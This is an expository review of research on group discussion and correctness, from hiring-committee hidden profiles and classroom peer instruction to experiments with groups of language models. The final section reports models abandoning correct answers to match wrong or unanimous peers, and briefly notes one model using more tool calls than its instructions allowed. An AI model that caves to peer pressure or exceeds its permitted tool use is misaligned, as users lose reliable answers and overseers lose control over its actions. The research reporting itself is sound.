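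Faulmüller and colleagues used the 25% figure to calculate how often groups would succeed if their members exchanged every fact perfectly and only this attachment to a first choice held them back. If one member who sees that A is best is enough to persuade the group ("truth wins"), a group of three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. They therefore concluded that almost half of groups would fail for this reason alone. If the group needs two such members, only 16% succeed, which isn't significantly different from the 7% of real groups that did.

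The 58% estimate is probably too high, because a member who prefers A in a hiring decision has no proof to offer. It is also imprecise, because with only 16 students, the true share who find A alone could easily be 10% or 50%, and the same formula would then give 27% or 88%. The comparison between 25% and 78% is much stronger evidence than the estimate derived from it.

### How a first choice changes the weight of later facts

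Suppose member X in the worked example has settled on B, and Z tells her a6, a point in A's favor. The fact conflicts with her belief, so she suspects that one of them is wrong and examines the fact. Almost any fact about a candidate has some weakness if someone looks for it. "Colleagues find A helpful" might come from a friend, or might not matter much for the job. When somebody repeats b2, X accepts it without looking for weaknesses because it fits her belief. By the end of the discussion, the facts for A seem less important and less credible to her than the facts for B, and she sincerely concludes that B is still ahead.

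She has to discount the facts for A quite heavily to reach this conclusion. There are seven facts for A and four for B, so B stays ahead only if she counts each fact for A at less than four sevenths of its value. If she also counts each fact for B at 1.3 times its value, she can count each fact for A at about three quarters. If she instead counts all the facts she brought herself at full value, she has to discount only the four new ones, but by more than three quarters.

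Faulmüller and colleagues stress that uneven attention is enough to produce this bias, so it needn't be a defense of one's pride. In the experiments with the discussion record, people rated how important and how accurate each fact was and whether it counted for or against a candidate. They gave better ratings to facts that fitted their first choice, and this difference statistically explained much of their tendency to keep that choice. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003), in *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, found that whether a fact fits people's preference affects how they evaluate it, regardless of whether other members know it too. Their participants also preferred to discuss and ask for facts that fitted their preference. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) describe a still earlier form of the same bias, in which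 people interpret new information to suit a first leaning before they have committed to anything.

A proof remains convincing under extra scrutiny, since a competent person who looks for weaknesses in the two-case argument about Anne will find none. A fact about a job candidate is less likely to hold up when someone looks for reasons to dismiss it, so the person who examines it most carefully may be the least persuaded by it.

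The bias should therefore shrink as the answer becomes easier to demonstrate. In *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*, Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt varied how demonstrable the task was and what members knew about one another's preferences. Greater demonstrability reduced the bias, but only when members did not know what the others preferred. Members who knew they were in the majority were more biased against contradicting facts that came from only one person, and they solved the hidden profile less often than members in the minority. In most real meetings people learn early on who prefers what, so a more demonstrable task might help them less than expected.

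### What people forget and what nobody can correct

Most groups in these experiments have to work from memory. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, suspected that this explains much of the groups' failure. They repeated the election experiment but gave each fact a known dollar value, so students didn't have to judge whether, say, military service mattered. A group earned $1 for every positive trait of the candidate it chose and lost 50 cents for every negative one.

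Groups chose the best candidate in all 12 decisions when they could bring their notes, but in 2 of 18 when they had to rely on memory. The decisions with notes always came last, so practice may have helped a little. But such a large difference is hard to explain by practice, and Lightle and colleagues never told the students that they had missed a better candidate.

When group members have notes and a payment rule, the decision is hardly a judgmental task any more, because they can add up each candidate's value and check one another's sums. They do as well as one would expect on an easy intellective task.

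Without notes, even a group that shared everything it remembered would usually have chosen wrongly. Students remembered about a third of what they had read, so a group of four would remember about a third of the facts known to only one member but about 80% of the facts known to everyone. In one of the elections, the best candidate was worth $6 and the favorite $2. To such a group, the best candidate would seem worth about $1.05 and the favorite $2.54, because the group would have forgotten most of the best candidate's good points and most of the favorite's bad ones. The researchers calculated that members would have to remember at least 58% of their facts to have an even chance of finding the best candidate.

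Lightle and colleagues then made the facts much easier to remember by giving each candidate seven traits instead of 16. Students recalled 85% of their facts correctly, and from this the researchers predicted that groups would find the best candidate 78% of the time. The groups did so in 14 of 40 decisions (35%). This was less than half the predicted rate, though far above the 5% share of members who had preferred that candidate beforehand.

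The main cause seems to be that members remembered 13% of their facts wrongly, for example recalling a good point as a bad one. When everybody had read the fact, the others usually noticed the mistake, and the group wrote the fact down correctly in 124 of 141 cases (88%). But when only one member had read it, nobody could correct her. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favor the wrong candidate, so the group can correct mistakes in the evidence for that candidate but not in the evidence for the right one. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have chosen the best candidate 67% of the time if they could have corrected both kinds of mistake equally often, which would remove about half of the failures.

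The researchers found little sign that groups misjudged the facts in front of them. In 93% of cases, the group chose the candidate who came out best, or tied for best, on its own checklist. Members did forget bad points about their favorite more often than other facts, but correcting this would have raised the success rate to about 40% at most. Students also misremembered 16.5% of their favorite's bad or neutral points as better than they were, compared with 7.3% for the other candidates. Some of what looks like bad memory may therefore come from the same attachment to a first choice, affecting what people remember rather than how they weigh it.

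This doesn't invalidate the results of Faulmüller and her colleagues. Their students with the three lists could study them for as long as they needed, and those who read the same lists without first choosing a favorite mostly got the answer right, so forgetting can't explain the difference. The students also had to decide for themselves how much each fact counted, which leaves room for biased weighing, whereas a payment rule removes nearly all of it. A hiring committee that meets a week after the interviews has both problems, because it has no rule for weighing the facts and its members have forgotten some of them.

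The memory results also give a listener some reason to doubt a fact that only one person reports, since only about 87% of the facts that students reported in the easier version of the task were right. But the listener should give such a fact only slightly less weight. Even if every mistake had turned a point against A into a point for A, member X should give the four new facts about three quarters of their full weight, and A would still lead B by roughly six to four.

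### When most people have the same wrong idea

People who discuss a question of fact without a map or a reference book may have no way of showing who is right. Koriat, in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, studied pairs of students in this position. One experiment asked which of two irregular lines was longer, and another asked whether statements about geography were true. Koriat deliberately included some questions that most people get wrong, such as whether Lima, in Peru, is west of Miami. (It isn't, but people tend to picture South America directly below North America.)

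In the geography experiment, 80 students answered alone, then agreed on answers in pairs, and then answered alone again.

| | Correct alone, before | Correct as a pair | Correct alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements most people judge correctly | 79% | 89% | 83% |
| Statements most people misjudge | 34% | 21% | 26% |

The pairs with the lines showed the same pattern. Over all the questions, they did no better than individuals, because their gains on one kind of question canceled their losses on the other. Their confidence rose on both kinds. When a pair reached a wrong answer to a misleading question, its members were surer of it than they had been of their own answers, and so were less likely to look for a mistake.

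Part of the reason is that the more confident partner tends to prevail, and on misleading questions that partner is more often wrong. But the more confident partner won only 58% of disagreements about the lines and 65% of those about geography. The pairs also did worse on the misleading questions than they would have by always taking the more confident partner's answer, so the conversation itself must have contributed to their errors. Koriat suggests that people answer such questions from a small sample of clues, drawn from a stock that most people share. If most of those clues favor the wrong answer, two people who compare notes will usually have more reasons for it than either had alone.

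Nearly everyone also starts out wrong on the marriage puzzle, but one good argument is enough to outweigh any number of bad reasons. A student had no such argument about Lima unless she could remember an actual longitude.

### A discussion compared with a silent vote

Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They showed a series of statements about politics and general knowledge, about half of them false, to 250 students in groups of five. Each group decided by majority vote whether a statement was true. Some groups voted in silence, and others could first exchange messages for up to three minutes. Burdea and Woon sorted the statements by how many people had leaned towards the correct answer beforehand.

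| | Individual votes, no chat | Group decisions, no chat | Individual votes after chat | Group decisions after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (over 60% leaned the right way) | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard (under 40%) | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Chatting doubled the success rate on hard statements and reduced it on easy ones. The researchers suspect that discussing an easy statement raises needless doubts. On easy statements, groups did worse when replies between members made up a larger share of their messages. But members' individual votes were slightly more accurate after the chat than before, which would be unexpected if the chat had confused them.

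Voting arithmetic explains the drop on easy statements better. If five people vote independently and each has a 77% chance of being right, the majority is right 92% of the time, exactly as in the silent groups. After a chat, about two thirds of the votes were unanimous, compared with fewer than one in five without it. A group whose members all vote alike is right only as often as one of them, and after chatting the groups were right almost exactly as often as their members, so on easy statements they lost the advantage of five independent votes. On hard statements losing independence helped, because when five independent voters are each right 33% of the time, the majority is right only 20% of the time. Chatting also raised the accuracy of individual votes on hard statements from 33% to 44%, which voting arithmetic can't explain.

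The choice of comparison therefore explains part of the disagreement with Koriat, who compared pairs with individuals. When compared with individuals, the groups that chatted also did better on easy statements, with 83% correct against 77% for the silent individual votes. But the results still conflict on hard statements, where Koriat's pairs did worse than individuals and the groups of five did better.

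Burdea and Woon counted people who said they had no idea as wrong, so some of their hard statements may have left people unsure, whereas Koriat's misled them. People who are unsure seem to learn more easily from others. A group of five is also more likely than a pair to include somebody who knows a relevant fact. One statement claimed that the first modern Summer Olympics, in 1896, took place in Rome. A member who knows that they took place in Athens can say so, and every group that chatted about this statement got it right. Another statement was a senator's claim that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks on gun sales. Fact-checkers had rated it true, but every group that chatted about it got it wrong. Whether talk helps seems to depend a good deal on what the group's members already know.

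In the chats, groups used more words and gave more facts and arguments about the harder statements. But a larger share of facts and arguments didn't make a group significantly more accurate. At every level of difficulty, groups did better when their most talkative and most confident members had started out leaning toward the correct answer. Who makes an argument seems to matter a lot when members can't check it properly.

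Seeing other people's opinions without their reasons can have the opposite effect. In a 2019 experiment by Morton and colleagues, which Burdea and Woon discuss, telling voters how others had answered made majorities do better on easy questions and worse on hard ones. Something similar happened to Koriat's pairs, even though they could talk. Perhaps talk helps on a hard question only if it brings out something the members didn't already have in common.

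### Arguing about fake news

News stories give people more to argue about, even if they can't settle whether a story is true. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, had 111 students judge two real and two false stories on a scale from 1 to 6. One of the false stories claimed that mammograms raise the risk of thyroid cancer. The students then discussed two of the stories for six minutes in online groups of three, wrote down their own arguments about the other two, and judged all four again.

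The average accuracy rating rose from 3.84 to 4.35 for false stories that the students had discussed, where 6 means being sure that the story is false. It rose from 3.88 to 4.08 for false stories they had only written about, which could be chance. The difference between discussing and writing was only just significant (*p* = 0.047). Judgments of the real stories didn't improve, and if anything got slightly worse.

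Carbone and colleagues suggest that the results for real and false stories differed because a weak argument is enough to cast doubt on a story, but only solid evidence can confirm one. This is a sensible explanation, though discussion may simply have made the students more suspicious. The drop for the real stories is too small to show this, but two real stories are a poor test. One was a newspaper article saying that reusing surgical masks does more harm than wearing none, and a student who doubted that may have had good reasons.

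The researchers also compared each student's accuracy with that of the partners she had talked to. About seven in ten students improved when their partners had been more accurate than they were, but so did 15 of the 22 whose partners had been exactly as accurate. When the partners had been less accurate, only 16 of 44 students got worse and 11 got better. Much of this pattern may come from a general drift toward disbelief rather than from students following good arguments and resisting bad ones. However, partners' accuracy did predict a student's final judgment in a separate analysis that took her own first judgment into account.

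In four groups, every member at first believed the false story, but 5 of those 12 students judged it false after the discussion. Koriat's results suggest that such groups would instead become surer of their mistake. Twelve people and two false stories are too few to show that arguing reliably prevents this, particularly because the stories were chosen for being debatable, and Carbone and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

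## Evidence from classrooms

Many teachers in ordinary courses have students answer questions alone and then again after talking with classmates. In *peer instruction*, which the physicist Eric Mazur made popular, the teacher asks a multiple-choice question, and students answer it alone, discuss it with a neighbor and answer again. In a *two-stage exam*, students take a test alone, hand it in, and then take all or part of it again in small groups. Unlike most laboratory puzzles, the questions cover subjects the students are still learning, and the answers often count toward a grade.

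### Neighbors who disagree

Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, followed 208 students through six psychology and educational psychology classes. The students answered 86 questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, both before and after talking to a neighbor. One question asked which of four behaviors is a fixed action pattern and not a reflex. (The answer is a male bowerbird building an elaborate nest.)

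After the discussions, students had corrected 28% of their wrong answers and abandoned 5% of their right ones. Many neighbors had agreed from the start, and they hardly ever changed their answers. Students who disagreed with their neighbors corrected 42% of their wrong answers and abandoned 21% of their right ones. The 42% is close to the rate at which people in the laboratory switched after reading a good argument.

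The 42% probably understates how often students with the right answer persuaded those with a wrong one, because the published percentages imply that about three in ten students with a wrong answer had a neighbor with a different wrong answer. If none of those students found the right answer, then about 60% of the students with a wrong answer whose neighbor had the right one switched to it.

Students were more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one, even at the same level of confidence. After allowing for both partners' confidence, Tullis and Goldstone found that being correct multiplied the odds of keeping one's answer by about 4.5. In their model, when both partners have average confidence, a student has about a 46% chance of keeping a wrong answer and a 79% chance of keeping a right one. Each extra point of confidence on the ten-point scale multiplied the odds by only 1.25, so being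 right had about the same effect as being seven points more confident.

Good arguments are the most likely reason, but the model isn't enough to confirm this. A single rating is a rough measure of confidence, and a student who knows the answer may sound more confident than her rating suggests. Her neighbor may also remember that she was right last week.

Overall, accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. It would have reached 69% if pairs had always adopted the more confident partner's answer, and 80% if they had adopted the right answer whenever either partner had it. The discussions therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement. Tullis and Goldstone are reluctant to call the rest a loss, since a student can pick the right option without a convincing reason for it. Discussion also made neighbors who agreed on a wrong answer about one point more confident in it.

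In earlier research, physics students corrected 59% of their wrong answers and physiology students 57%, about twice the rate in the psychology classes. A student's chance of switching depends partly on how many of her neighbors already know the answer, so this difference doesn't show that answers in physics are easier to check.

### Pairs who have to agree

Singh, in *Effectiveness of group interaction on conceptual standardized test performance*, studied pairs who had to give a joint answer. Introductory physics students worked alone for 50 minutes on a test of 32 five-option questions about electricity and magnetism. They handed in their answers and then, without being told which were right, took the same test with a partner of their choice. The first report covers 37 pairs, and Singh (2016), in *Impact of peer interaction on conceptual test performance*, adds a second class of the same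 size. The table shows the results for both classes.

| Who had the right answer alone | Share of cases | Joint answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners | 36% | 100% |
| One partner | 40% | 78% |
| Neither partner | 24% | 29% |

The 78% is hard to compare with the lower results from the psychology classes, because one partner in each of these pairs had to give in, whereas the psychology students could go on disagreeing. Tossing a coin between the partners' two answers would have picked the right one half the time.

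Pairs scored 74%, close to the 76% they would have scored if they had followed "truth wins" exactly and never found an answer that neither partner had. They lost about 9 percentage points by rejecting a correct partner's answer, but mostly offset this loss by gaining about 7 points from correct answers that neither partner had chosen alone.

Those 7 points could have come from lucky guesses, so Singh looked at pairs in which both partners had first chosen a wrong option. If both had chosen the same one, guessing among the other four options would have led them to a new wrong answer three times as often as to the right one. In the first class, these pairs picked the right answer in 22% of cases and a new wrong one in 8%. When the partners had chosen two different wrong options, they moved to the right answer in 34% of cases and to a new wrong one in 14%, although guessing would have favored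 a new wrong answer by two to one.

This rules out blind guessing, but a student torn between two options might have chosen the right one on a second look without help. To see how much people improve without a partner, Singh had 178 students in other courses take the test alone twice, two weeks apart. Their average rose from 57% to 63%. Among students who had worked in pairs after their first attempt, the average rose from 56% to 74% when they took the test alone two weeks later. These students had seen the questions one more time, but that probably mattered little, because pairs who took the test together without first trying it alone did about as well as pairs who had.

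On the later test, about 80% of the students' answers matched the ones their pairs had chosen. Most students had evidently not given in just to reach a joint answer, though some may have remembered the answer without understanding it.

In *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions*, Smith, Wood and colleagues (2009) had genetics students (350, according to Tips for Teachers' *Research Bite #73*) answer a question alone, discuss it and answer it again. Each student then worked alone on a second question about the same concept, to test whether their understanding transferred. Smith and colleagues found that discussion improved understanding even in groups where nobody had known the answer to the first question. These students had no correct member to copy, so they must have worked something out.

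### Which answers are easy to defend

More advanced students were more likely to agree on the right answer when one of them had it. Ghimire and Singh (2025), in *How often does unguided peer interaction lead to correct response consensus?*, gave the electricity and magnetism test to 42 first-year graduate students in 20 groups, nearly all of them pairs. When some members were right and others wrong, the group gave the right answer in 88% of 215 cases. When nobody was right, the group still gave the right answer in 8 of 43 cases (19%). *Using Unguided Peer Collaboration to Facilitate Early Educators' Pedagogical Development* (2025) reports corresponding rates of 93% and 72% for physics teaching assistants who took a test on magnetism.

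Brundage, Malespina and Singh (2023), in *Peer interaction facilitates co-construction of knowledge in quantum mechanics*, also found that groups usually gave the correct answer when one member had already found it alone. When no member had, success varied by question. These groups generally did well on questions that about half of the students could answer alone, perhaps because students who missed such a question were often close to the answer.

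Results for individual questions reveal more about checking than these averages do. Ghimire and Singh also list them for the introductory students. On the four questions below, pairs had similar overall scores, but a correct partner's chance of prevailing varied greatly.

| What the question asked | All joint answers that were right | Right when one partner had been right |
|---|---|---|
| How a charge moves if it starts at rest in a magnetic field | 55% | 85% |
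| Where charge collects in a metal bar moving through a magnetic field | 52% | 91% |
| How electric fields compare when lines of equal voltage have different spacing | 57% | 53% |
| Which way a magnetic field points, given the motion of an electron | 54% | 55% |

The first question is easy to settle once somebody gives the reason. A magnetic field pushes only on moving charges, so a charge at rest stays where it is. A partner who has taken the course can check this against a rule she already knows. For the electron, students have to use the right-hand rule, which finds the direction of the force from the directions of the fingers and thumb, and then remember to reverse the result for a negative charge. If two partners get opposite directions, each may get the same answer again by repeating the procedure.

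The other questions fit this explanation less well. The metal bar question also requires the hand rule, yet correct partners nearly always prevailed. Another question, about a charge at rest between two magnets, has the same one-sentence explanation as the first question, but correct partners prevailed only 72% of the time. With about 30 disagreeing pairs per question, some of the variation is due to chance. A proper test would have somebody rate how easy each answer is to check before seeing the results.

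The question that graduate students found hardest had a wrong answer with a good argument behind it. In the question, one charge is inside an uncharged hollow metal sphere and another is outside. The metal shields the inner charge, so there is no net force on it, but there is a net force on the outer charge. Working alone, 26% of the students answered correctly, while 48% answered that the forces on the two charges are equal and opposite. An undergraduate who gave this wrong answer explained that the sphere has no effect because it is uncharged, and that Newton's laws require the forces to be equal and opposite. Newton's laws do hold, but the charges in the metal also exert forces, so the *net* forces on the two charges need not be equal and opposite.

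As with the stamp problem, a correct student also has to refute the wrong argument. Seven of the ten groups with a correct member gave the right answer. Of the ten groups with no correct member, only one gave the right answer, and seven wrongly settled on equal and opposite forces.

### Exams that groups take again

Students take exams more seriously than practice questions, and they often know their groups well. *A Quantitative Framework for the Analysis of Two-Stage Exams* (Martin, 2018) analyzed 12 exams in statistics and evolutionary biology, which students took mostly in groups of three after working together for at least four weeks. A student's group was right 72% of the time when she had been wrong alone, and wrong only 5% of the time when she had been right alone.

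The groups recorded their answers on scratch cards that showed at once whether an answer was right, so members could learn whose arguments to trust, as in the trivia experiment. This may have helped even when nobody started with the right answer. In 28 cases, all members of a group had individually chosen the same wrong answer, and in 16 of these the group got the question right on its first try.

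On one exam, all 35 groups correctly answered a question that about half of the students had missed alone. On another question on the same exam, three groups chose a wrong answer even though every member had answered correctly alone. Martin found no relationship between how easy questions were for individuals and how well groups collaborated on them. This would make sense if persuasion depends more on how hard an answer is to check than on how hard it is to find, but Martin didn't measure how hard the answers were to check.

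In *Collaboration or copying?*, Beatty looked for signs that teams simply vote or follow their best student. The 29 teams came from three physics courses, and members could submit different answers if they still disagreed. When members disagreed at first but later all agreed, they typically chose the team's most popular original answer only about half the time. Every team sometimes overruled even its most influential member, and 17 teams agreed at least once on an answer that no member had originally chosen.

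Beatty concludes that most or all teams chose answers on their merits. The teams clearly did more than count votes, but these measures show whose answer a team chose, not whether it was right. A team could score well on all of them by talking its best student into wrong answers. Beatty also looked for a link between these patterns and how much teams improved, but found no convincing evidence of one.

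Written solutions leave less room for lucky guesses. *Learning Benefits of Collaborative Exams* (Garaschuk, 2022) compared 62 group solutions to calculus questions with the best solution that any member had written alone. The groups matched their best member 42 times, did better 14 times and did worse 6 times. In five of the six cases where the group did worse, exactly one member had solved the problem alone.

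Jang, Lasry and colleagues also used open-ended questions in *Collaborative exams* (2017). Half of the teams that started without a correct answer found one, but a computer scored the group round, so some teams may have learned that an answer was wrong in time to try another.

### Friends and answer keys

Teachers seldom assign partners at random, although Beatty did so in two of the three courses. In the psychology classes, students were right 64% of the time before discussion, but a correct student's neighbor was also right 78% of the time. Tullis and Goldstone suggest that students tend to sit near others who understand the material about as well as they do. When two such students disagree, the one who is right may be nearly as unsure as the other, which would make correct answers look less persuasive than they would be between strangers. Friendship may have the opposite effect. Singh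 cites research in which friends were more likely than students who didn't know each other to justify their solutions and check their answers.

Most of these studies also record only a group's answer, not how the group reached it. Ghimire and Singh acknowledge that some students may have dominated while others agreed. In Singh's first class, the weakest third of students scored 72% working with a partner from the strongest third, but only 61% alone two weeks later. Singh suspected that the stronger partners had subdued them. Across both classes, though, weak students did about equally well on the later test whoever their partner had been.

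Students can also count on several things that members of a hiring committee can't. They know that the teacher has an answer, and they can assume that one of the listed options is right and that the course has taught them enough to find it. This largely satisfies two of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, a shared system and enough information, before anyone speaks. When two students disagree, they also know that at least one of them has made a mistake and that the teacher can say who.

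## Experiments with groups of language models

With language models, researchers can record every model's answer before it sees any other, run the same discussion hundreds of times, and take away the tools for checking an answer, all of which are hard to do with people. But models are not people, and a model may have seen a famous puzzle many times in its training data. Models also differ greatly from one another. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to reconsider their answers to exam questions without showing them anything new, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

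### A wrong answer and the tools to check it

*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) tested one model, Claude Opus 5, on 53 factual questions that it couldn't reliably answer from memory. In some trials the model could search the web, open pages and run code. In others it could only search, and Liu told it to stop after three searches. After the model committed to an answer, Liu showed it another, presented as a different AI system's conclusion. This second answer was always wrong but close, such as a publication date when the question asked for the date of an event.

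| First answer | What happened after the wrong answer arrived | All tools | Search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed right | 205 | 65 |
| Right | Changed to the incoming answer | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Changed to some other wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Changed to the incoming answer | 2 | 64 |
| Wrong | Became right | 3 | 14 |
| Wrong | Stayed wrong in some other way | 0 | 63 |

The model switched to the incoming answer in only 3 of 212 trials when it had all its tools, and in 66 of 209 when it had only search. Of those 66 switches, 64 occurred in the 141 trials where its first answer was wrong.

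The tools seem to have protected the model mainly by letting it find the right answer beforehand. With all the tools, only five of its first answers were wrong, and it replaced two of those with the incoming answer. With search alone, it kept 65 of its 68 right answers. So a model that has already found the right answer is hard to mislead, but five cases are too few to show whether good tools help a model that starts out wrong.

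In other trials, the model was given the wrong answer before it had looked into the question. It then adopted that answer 54% of the time with search alone and 4% with all its tools. The 54% fell to 32% when the model committed to an answer first, though the instructions in those trials also differed in length and wording.

When Liu also put the correct answer first, with search alone, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 99.5%. Putting a wrong answer first left accuracy at 34%, so the wrong answers must mostly have replaced other wrong answers. If incoming answers never replaced right ones, the model accepted about 99% of the right answers it received and 80% of the wrong ones. With rates this close, the model's acceptance of an answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Yet the model's average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from about 46 to 69 when a wrong answer came first.

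A correct member of a group has to give its answer to members who have already committed to a wrong one, but Liu never sent a correct answer to a model in that position. In about 16% of trials, the model also used more tool calls than its instructions allowed, so under rules set in advance Liu treats all these results as exploratory.

A model may also give up a right answer even when it has all the evidence it needs. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence for a question together with a message from another model. The messages often corrected mistakes. But of the 2,667 answers that the models could get right from the evidence alone, 297 (11%) became wrong when the message was included. For one combination of model and task, the rate was 32%. Of the 82 errors that the researchers examined, 77 repeated the exact wrong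 answer in the message. Answering first gave these models no clear protection, and neither did labeling the message as coming from an unverified tool.

Gong and colleagues then rewrote messages to reach the opposite conclusion while keeping the layout and the cited evidence. In all 11 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell when they corrupted a right conclusion and rose when they corrected a wrong one. In four of nine further tests, changing little more than the stated conclusion had a significant effect, even though the reasoning no longer supported that conclusion. By contrast, when people read an argument about the marriage puzzle that no longer fitted the question, nearly all of them rejected it.

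### When reasons come with the answers

In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues gave multiple-choice exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an older model, and followed up on 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed. Each copy answered again under three conditions, always starting from its first answer: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning. Copies changed 37% of their answers when reconsidering alone, so counting every change after a discussion would greatly overstate the discussion's effect.

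In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer under the first two conditions but adopted a peer's answer when it saw the reasoning. The copy went from wrong to right in 146 of these cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175. When Trouche and colleagues showed people printed arguments, nobody gave up a correct answer. But those arguments concerned short puzzles, while many exam questions depend on knowledge that the reader may lack.

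The 487 cases also leave out every answer that changed more easily, so they don't measure the whole effect of reasoning. Over all the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42% after the models reconsidered alone, 44% after they saw the others' answers and 46% after they saw the others' reasoning too. But over the full set of 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both after reconsidering alone and after seeing the reasoning, because the reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

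About half of the copies that started out wrong and stuck to their answer when reconsidering alone had no peer with the right answer to learn from. When Hao and colleagues made up the peers' answers themselves, accuracy was 6% with none of four peers right, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. A single correct peer raised accuracy by only 8 percentage points, so these results look more like majority rule than "truth wins".

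To find out what makes a wrong answer persuasive, the researchers told a model that it had previously given the right answer and showed it one peer who disagreed. The table shows how often the model adopted the peer's wrong answer.

| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| A claim that the answer was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
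| General text that didn't solve the problem | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A plausible but mistaken rationale for that question | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The mistaken rationale misled all three models most often. GPT-4o also switched more often after text that merely resembled reasoning, while DeepSeek switched less often. GPT-4o's rates were high partly because the researchers picked questions on which it had seemed easy to mislead. The rationales were also longer than the other texts. No model saw a comparable argument for a right answer, so sound reasoning might have persuaded them even more often. But the models, much like the children with the stamp problem, had trouble with a specific argument that contained a hidden mistake.

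Answers without reasons can also do a lot of harm when they all agree. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small, older models only the answers of six invented peers. When all six peers were wrong, the models abandoned 63% of their right answers, compared with 16% when the peers were divided. When all six were right, the models corrected 52% of their wrong answers, compared with 33% when they were divided. Qu and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to mislead a model than to correct it.

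Their comparison exaggerates the difference, because three of the divided peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer was therefore already the most common one among the divided peers, which left less room for correction. The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers nearly every time, whether they were right (98%) or wrong (96%), while Gemma-2-9B seldom did (5% and 18%).

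### Unanimous and still wrong

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven companies whether pieces of code were correct. The models first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, they saw the others' verdicts, each with up to 400 characters of reasoning.

A single round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After the third round, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and every one of those verdicts was unanimous. Unanimous errors had therefore risen from 8 to 22, and anyone who used disagreement as a warning sign would have missed all 22. One model had spotted a bug but withdrew its objection because most of the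 other reviewers had called the program correct.

Much of the agreement would have come about without any discussion. In a comparison on 280 programs, unanimity rose from 43% to 84% when each model rechecked the programs alone. It reached about 90% when the models saw the others' verdicts, and about 94% when they also saw reasons. These reasons may have been too short to demonstrate a bug, and the models couldn't run the code. Shu also had to leave out about half of the original 600 programs because some replies contained no readable verdict. The models had disagreed most about those programs, so the results apply to the easier ones.

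A group of models may also agree on the right answer because its members already know it. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 of the online chats about the four cards, replacing each person with a model that started from that person's real first answer. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its reasoning mode, 84% of groups agreed on the right cards and 12% on wrong ones. Among the human groups, 11% agreed on the right cards and 13% on wrong ones, partly because many participants never wrote anything.

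Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic of the puzzle. Only 25% of the model groups agreed on the right cards, and 74% agreed on wrong ones. The model had probably relied on its knowledge of a famous puzzle before, though the new words also make the rule sound less natural.

Without its reasoning mode, the same model depended much more on what the others wrote. When the models couldn't see one another's messages, 26% of groups ended up agreeing on the right cards in the original puzzle and 5% on wrong ones. When they could, these figures rose to 55% and 32%, so the messages spread both right and wrong answers.

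### Dissent that stays private

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, asked models for two answers in every round, one for the group and one in private. In their theory, a model that disagrees with the majority it sees goes along in public with probability *c*. When it does, its private answer also changes with probability *a*. A third number, *γ*, measures how much more often open disagreement leads to a right answer than to a wrong one. A small correct minority can then grow only if *c* is below

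> *c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

For example, if *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is about 0.55, so the models must voice at least 45% of their disagreements.

On hidden profiles, groups gained less from discussion the further *c* was above this limit. The same was true on two of three other sets of tasks. Switching off a model's reasoning mode increased the gain, because the model then kept its own private answer more often. Models in reasoning mode also tended to share facts that supported their own choice and leave out facts the group needed. A "private" answer here is what a model writes when told that nobody will see it, and it may not reflect a settled belief.

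Language models can disagree openly without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models debated opinion questions in a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. They reported strong agreement far less often when told to be hostile, but in 92% to 97% of comparisons a model ended with the option it had started with. The questions had no right answer, and the models mostly reported strong agreement when given no instruction about tone, so they may have had little reason to switch.

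### Students, models and knowing when to defer

*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of medical students, groups of models, and students paired with a model. The students and models answered medical questions alone, discussed them and answered again.

The researchers also estimated in advance how much the stronger partner in a pair would gain in accuracy if it adopted the weaker partner's answer only at the confidence levels where the weaker partner was more often right. For trios, they estimated how much the majority would gain by deferring to a lone dissenter under the same rule.

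| Who talked | Whose accuracy | Before | After | Possible gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | Stronger partner | 80.3% | 77.7% | 0.0 |
| Three models | Majority vote | 78.0% | 78.5% | 0.0 |
| Three students | Majority vote | 78.6% | 85.5% | 2.9 |
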